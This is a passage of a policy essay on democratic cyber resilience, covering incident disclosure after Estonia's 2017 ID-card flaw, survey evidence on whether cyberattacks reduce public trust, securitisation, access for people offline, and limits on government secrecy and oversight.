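They also want a permanent team that explains common forms of manipulation in advance and rebuts false stories quickly. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency for this since 2022, and Taiwanese ministries publish a signed clarification within about an hour of a rumour appearing.

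The effect of a 24-hour deadline for disclosing incidents depends on what counts as an incident. Estonia's best-known example of openness is its handling of the 2017 ID-card flaw. Researchers warned the state on 30 August, and the prime minister told the public six days later. A presentation hosted by CERT.LV, Latvia's cyber incident response team, describes this approach as aggressively open and calls it the only way to ensure credibility and cooperation. But it also classifies the flaw as "not an incident" because nobody had broken a card yet, so a duty to disclose incidents might not have covered it. The law should also cover serious vulnerabilities, and allow more time where disclosure would help attackers before a fix is ready.

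The law also needs to define when the 24 hours begin. If they had begun when Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its Medicare portal, Australians would have heard about the intrusion eight days earlier.

Quick statements can also be misleading. In September 2017 ERR News' *Survey* reported experts' estimate that cracking all the faulty cards would cost about 60 billion euros. The researchers' own figures put the cost at about $750 million, though the two estimates may not cover the same expenses. The higher estimate is misleading even if it is correct, because it comes to 80,000 euros a card, which a foreign intelligence service could easily afford. An early announcement should therefore give the risk to a single person as well as the total cost, and the state should correct it when it learns more.

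Oversight is the weakest part of the policy. Raieste and colleagues would let a regulator order an unsafe login service to shut down, but the people overseeing the defenders could only recommend suspending a tool, which a government can ignore. There seems to be no good reason for a surveillance tool to be harder to stop than a login service.

### Whether attacks reduce trust

The best-known test of the claim about trust is a cyberattack on the night of 9 September 2020, when ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, disabled 30 servers at a hospital in Düsseldorf. The hospital had to send a 78-year-old woman to another city for emergency surgery, and she died.

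Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state about three weeks later and published the results in 2022. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, and classified people as exposed to the attack if they picked it, which 58% did. They then matched people who knew about the attack with similar people who didn't, which left a sample of 595.

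People who knew about the attack had less confidence that the German government and its security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks. The difference was 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.37 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Shandler and Gomez explain the fall by two emotions. Knowing about the attack raised both anger and dread, and anger increased confidence while dread reduced it. Multiplying the effect of the attack on each emotion by the emotion's effect on confidence gives

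anger: 0.493 × 0.135 ≈ +0.067

dread: 0.163 × 0.370 ≈ −0.060.

These almost cancel out, so the two emotions together explain almost none of the 0.2 fall. One possible explanation is that people who follow the news closely had less confidence in the government even before the attack, which matching on age, gender and income would not fully correct for.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, Gomez and Shandler describe the fall in trust as "sharp and enduring" and report that 83% of respondents had lost at least some trust. Their survey supports neither claim well, because they questioned people only once and so couldn't measure how much trust each person had lost or how long the effect lasted.

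*Trust at Risk* (2024) analyses the same 707 people by where they lived. Trust was highest near the hospital and lowest far from it, the reverse of the usual pattern after physical violence. The proposed explanation is that people far away imagined consequences worse than the real ones. If so, restoring a service quickly may do little for trust among people who only read about the failure.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect because researchers randomly choose who sees an attack. Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to people in the United States, Britain and Israel, about 600 in each country. The attacks did not reduce trust in the government's ability to protect people in any country. In the United States they increased it, apparently by making people angry.

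Elections may be different. For *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election and showed them invented news reports. Reports of cyberattacks reduced trust in the election, even when the target was the power grid. Voters for the losing side lost the most trust. Belief in the accuracy of the count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post. The researchers' summary doesn't give the size of the overall effect or how long it lasted.

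These findings can be compatible. An attack on a power station gives people a common enemy, whereas an attack near an election gives the losers a reason to doubt a result they already dislike. *Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the same people before and after an attack on an Israeli hospital and found that they interpreted the attack to fit their earlier beliefs. Partisanship also affects trust far more than any of these attacks seem to, and more server capacity will not change that. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from September 2024 in which 84% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans were confident that the votes would be counted accurately.

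### What happened to trust in Estonia

Estonia has real cases, but the data are thin. A European survey happened to be under way there when the 2007 attacks began. van de Nes (2023), in *The 2007 Cyberattacks in Estonia*, a student thesis, compares the 1,466 people interviewed before the attacks with the 49 interviewed during them. Satisfaction with the government was 0.67 points higher during the attacks, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard error of 0.415. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

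0.665 ± 1.96 × 0.415,

or from −0.15 to +1.48. The true effect could be a slight fall or a large rise. The government had also just moved the Soviet memorial, and riots had followed, so any change in satisfaction could have been due to these events and not to the attacks.

ERR News reports that pollsters questioned a larger sample, 1,468 people, within ten days of the announcement of the ID-card flaw in September 2017. The share who considered online voting necessary had fallen from 66.9% in April to 63.8%, while the share who considered it unnecessary had risen from 27.6% to 31.8%. If the April sample was about as large, chance alone could explain the fall but probably not the rise. Support for online banking and tax services stayed above 97%. A political scientist at the University of Tartu said he had expected a bigger effect.

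People's behavior is perhaps better evidence than their answers to pollsters. In the local elections that October, about 32% of voters voted online, compared with 21% in the 2013 local elections. By the 2023 parliamentary election, the share was about half. Online voting was already spreading, so the flaw may have slowed it, but it clearly didn't make people abandon the system. Their calm was not entirely well informed, though, because the 60-billion-euro estimate had made the danger to each card look smaller than it was.

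Together, the studies only weakly support the claim about trust. Cyberattacks can sometimes reduce confidence, particularly around elections, but the effects are small or inconsistent, and nobody has shown that they last. The link from lost trust to lost consent has even less support, because none of these studies tested whether people stopped obeying laws or paying taxes.

### Whether openness helps

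Shandler and Gomez found that people who knew many details of the Düsseldorf attack felt less dread, and they recommend that leaders release more information after an attack. But only 15% of those who had heard of the Düsseldorf attack knew all the details, and calm people may simply be more willing to read about cyberattacks. *Trust in Times of Cyber Crisis*, a comparison of five German municipalities after an attack on their shared IT provider, also describes efforts to repair trust as promising.

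Experiments on whether information increases trust in elections give mixed results. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and Hill, 2024) found that delayed results made voters suspicious, and that explaining the delay beforehand protected against this. But *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* (Scimex) reports that a real campaign among conservative voters in Texas in 2024 did not raise their general confidence in elections, in contrast to the large effects in recent survey experiments. Survey participants have to look at a message that people at home can ignore.

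Giving people a specific explanation before they need it seems more promising than running a general campaign to build trust. For example, a benefits office could tell claimants every year what will happen to their payments if its website fails. But the case for openness shouldn't depend on whether it increases trust, because then a government would have a reason to hide any failure that made it look bad.

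### Resilient autocracies and undeserved trust

Dictatorships can be resilient too, which is an obvious objection to calling resilience democratic. In *The Cyberfare State*, Kelemen contrasts two ways of running a digital state. In the authoritarian one, the state and companies combine their power for surveillance and attack, while in the other, the state, companies and individuals cooperate under the rule of law. An authoritarian state may keep its services running very well, and may find this easier because it doesn't have to explain itself to a court.

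This objection defeats the claim that resilience is good in itself, but resilience can still be valuable as a means of securing rights. A hospital's backup generator is useful in any country, and so is a backup for the benefits system. Whether resilience is democratic depends on what it protects and who can hold the defenders to account. Raieste and colleagues partly accept this, since they define national cyber resilience as keeping essential functions going "while preserving legal accountability".

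It is also a mistake to treat trust as an aim in itself, because people can trust a government that doesn't deserve it. Suppose a benefits office's AI assistant has been leaking medical files for six months and nobody outside the office knows. If the office discloses the leak, trust will fall, as it should. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, which goes only to trustworthy institutions.

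Shandler and colleagues want elected officials to treat trust as "a national asset" that they build and defend. This is sensible if it means explaining audits and fixing faults. But journalists, opposition parties and auditors also reduce trust in the government, often for good reasons. A state that tries to defend public trust will eventually be tempted to treat these critics as attackers. It is safer for the state to defend its services and let citizens form their own opinion of it.

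Auväärt describes cyber security as an "invisible continuity" that people mostly don't think about, and rightly so. Most people want their electricity to work the same way. But citizens can't judge the reliability of a service if they never see its failures, so someone independent has to record and publish them.

### When security justifies too much

Securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional powers or secrecy. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security researchers who study how political issues become security issues. They argue that a government succeeds in securitising an issue when its audience accepts that the danger is urgent enough to justify breaking the normal rules.

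*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) describes three ways this happens with computers. People imagine a chain of disasters, in which one damaged network brings down banks, hospitals and the army. They connect this to everyday experience, such as a stolen credit card, which makes the disaster seem more plausible. And they treat the subject as so technical that only experts can judge it, which makes political choices look neutral. The paper applies this to Estonia, where attacks blocked websites for a few weeks in 2007. The defence minister spoke of "a national security situation", and another official called the attacks a kind of terrorism.

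The five-step argument can be misused in the same way. If every outage threatens democracy, a government can justify monitoring all traffic on its networks to prevent one. It could then keep the data and search them for benefit fraud, and later for the organisers of a protest. Frightened citizens might demand this monitoring. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes experiments with about 10,000 people in four countries and warns that cyberattacks can encourage "violent and isolationist worldviews".

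When Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote, the predicted cyber disasters had not happened. Attacks have since become far more serious. In November 2026 an attack led Britain's benefits department to close online services that millions of people used. But Komaitis argues that centralised state control isn't necessarily the right response, even when the threat is real. A government should have to show that a particular power would reduce a particular danger, and that a less intrusive measure wouldn't work as well. Removing an old server from the internet, for example, improves security without collecting information about anyone.

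Voters have to rely on experts to assess a flaw in an encryption method, but they can decide for themselves whether the police may read the logs, how long an agency may keep them, and how much money to spend. Parliament should debate these questions even when the threat is classified.

### Shifting the burden to citizens

A government can also make resilience the citizen's job. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that cyber security campaigns treat ordinary people as partners, but also as a danger to others if they are careless. FBI officials once suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do. Kelemen wants citizens to be "active co-producers" of national resilience and thinks poor education leaves them the weakest link. Raieste and colleagues want schools to teach children to check the channel a message came through before they believe it.

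Some of this is reasonable, because only the person who receives a fraudster's call can hang up. But it also takes people's time, which governments rarely count. If a million Estonians each spent ten minutes a month checking whether messages are genuine, they would spend two million hours a year. At 15 euros an hour, that time would be worth 30 million euros, slightly more than the 29 million euros that fraudsters took in 2025. The checking might be worthwhile if it prevented much larger losses, but banks could perhaps prevent them more cheaply by delaying suspicious transfers.

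The burden should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most easily. A cardholder can protect her PIN, but in 2017 she couldn't have known that her card's chip produced weak keys. If someone had forged her signature and taken her savings, the state or the manufacturer should have paid. Without this rule, "shared responsibility" mostly means that the people with the least control over the system bear its losses.

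### People without digital access

People who have no computer, have lost their card or can't use a website because of a disability get nothing from an online service, however reliable it is, but they can still suffer when it fails. In June 2007 a server at the Danish Medicines Agency that carried all prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies broke down, and 20,000 Danes did not receive their medication. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention the case to show that digital systems affect even people who don't use computers.

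Counters and phone lines are expensive and, on a normal day, few people use them, as defenders of digital-only services point out. But during an outage the same counters and phone lines serve everyone, so part of their cost is for a fallback that the state needs anyway. People who prefer paper also keep this fallback working. If 5% of claimants use forms every day, staff know where the forms are and how to process them. Closing the counters saves money, but the state then loses this daily practice, which is its most realistic rehearsal for an outage.

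### What a government may keep secret

British departments have cited national security when refusing to say whether their AI systems have been compromised. A refusal doesn't prove that anything has happened. If departments answered "no" when their systems were safe and refused only when they weren't, every refusal would reveal a compromise. A department that wants to keep compromises secret therefore has to refuse even when there are none.

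This is a reasonable argument for keeping quiet about compromises of a single system, but not for withholding figures on the government as a whole. Suppose 20 departments report their AI compromises to an independent auditor, who publishes only the yearly total and the number of people affected. If the total is three, an attacker learns almost nothing about any single department, but voters learn that compromises are happening and, by comparing years, whether they are increasing.

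Refusals are also hard to challenge. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, a department that relies on the general national-security exemption must usually weigh it against the public interest, and the person asking can appeal. But the exemption for information supplied by the security agencies is absolute. The NCSC, which helps departments recover from attacks, is part of one of those agencies. If a department asks it for help, some of the facts about the attack may therefore fall under the absolute exemption.

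The details that help attackers are mostly different from the facts that voters need.

| Details that could help attackers | Facts that voters need |
|---|---|
| How the attacker got in, until someone has fixed the flaw | That someone got in, and to which service |
| The hidden text that manipulated an AI assistant | Whether the assistant gave wrong answers, and to how many people |
| How the department detected the attack | When it noticed, and when it told those affected |
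| Other systems with the same flaw | Whether the department is fixing them, and by when |
| Intelligence sources on the attacker | Whether ministers blame a foreign state, and how sure they are |

Some facts that the public should know could also help attackers for a while. For example, naming the affected service may point other attackers to it before a fix is ready. The solution is to delay publication until a set date, when the department must either publish or convince an independent reviewer that the danger persists. Pat McFadden's worry that details of the attack on the benefits department could help future attackers applies only to facts that attackers could use.

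People whose cases were affected have a stronger claim to information than voters in general. If someone manipulated an AI assistant and a claimant lost her benefit as a result, she can't appeal on that ground unless the office tells her. The office can tell her without describing the attack, for example by writing that the software made an error in her case and that an officer will decide it again.

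### Tests for democratic resilience

Suppose two countries suffer the same attack on their benefits systems. One restores the service in two hours, tells nobody, and leaves a few hundred people wrongly refused benefits. The other takes two days, explains what happened and decides the affected cases again. The first country has better continuity, but the second has done more to protect its citizens' rights. Four tests help to distinguish continuity from the protection of rights.

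One question is whether people can contest what an AI system did. A claimant should be able to find out that a failure or an attack affected her case, and to reach an official who can change the decision. Many people doubt that they have such control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment on AI in taxation, welfare and bail decisions, 49% of 3,594 participants wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted more. On average, participants also leaned towards agreeing that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives. Four of the five groups in the experiment had been assigned a scenario involving AI, so these figures may not match general public opinion.

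Estonia's log of data use helps people contest decisions, but X-Road identifies only organisations, so the log can only be as precise as the agencies' own records. If an AI assistant opens a claimant's file, the log should show that, because an entry naming only "the Unemployment Insurance Fund" could mean a case officer or a manipulated program.

Non-digital access is the easiest test to apply. An inspector can leave her phone and ID-card at home on an ordinary day and try to claim a benefit, collect a prescription and vote. Estonia does well on voting, because online voting closes on the Saturday evening before an election and people can still vote on paper on Sunday, even to replace a vote they cast online. An attack on the online system would cause serious trouble but would not by itself take away anyone's vote.

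Oversight is independent if the overseer doesn't report to the agency it oversees, can see the classified evidence, and can order the agency to stop. The doctrine's overseers would have the right to inspect but could only make recommendations. A judge or a parliamentary body with the power to suspend a tool would meet this standard. Such a body might occasionally stop a useful tool by mistake, so the agency should be able to appeal quickly.

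Emergency powers also need an end date. Raieste and colleagues would put a time limit on shutdown orders, but they don't set one for the defenders' advance authority to act against attacks. Parliament could make that authority expire every year unless members vote to renew it, after seeing how often the defenders used it, against whom and with what result. This would require one debate a year, and the vote should be easy to win if the threat is still as serious as the government believes.
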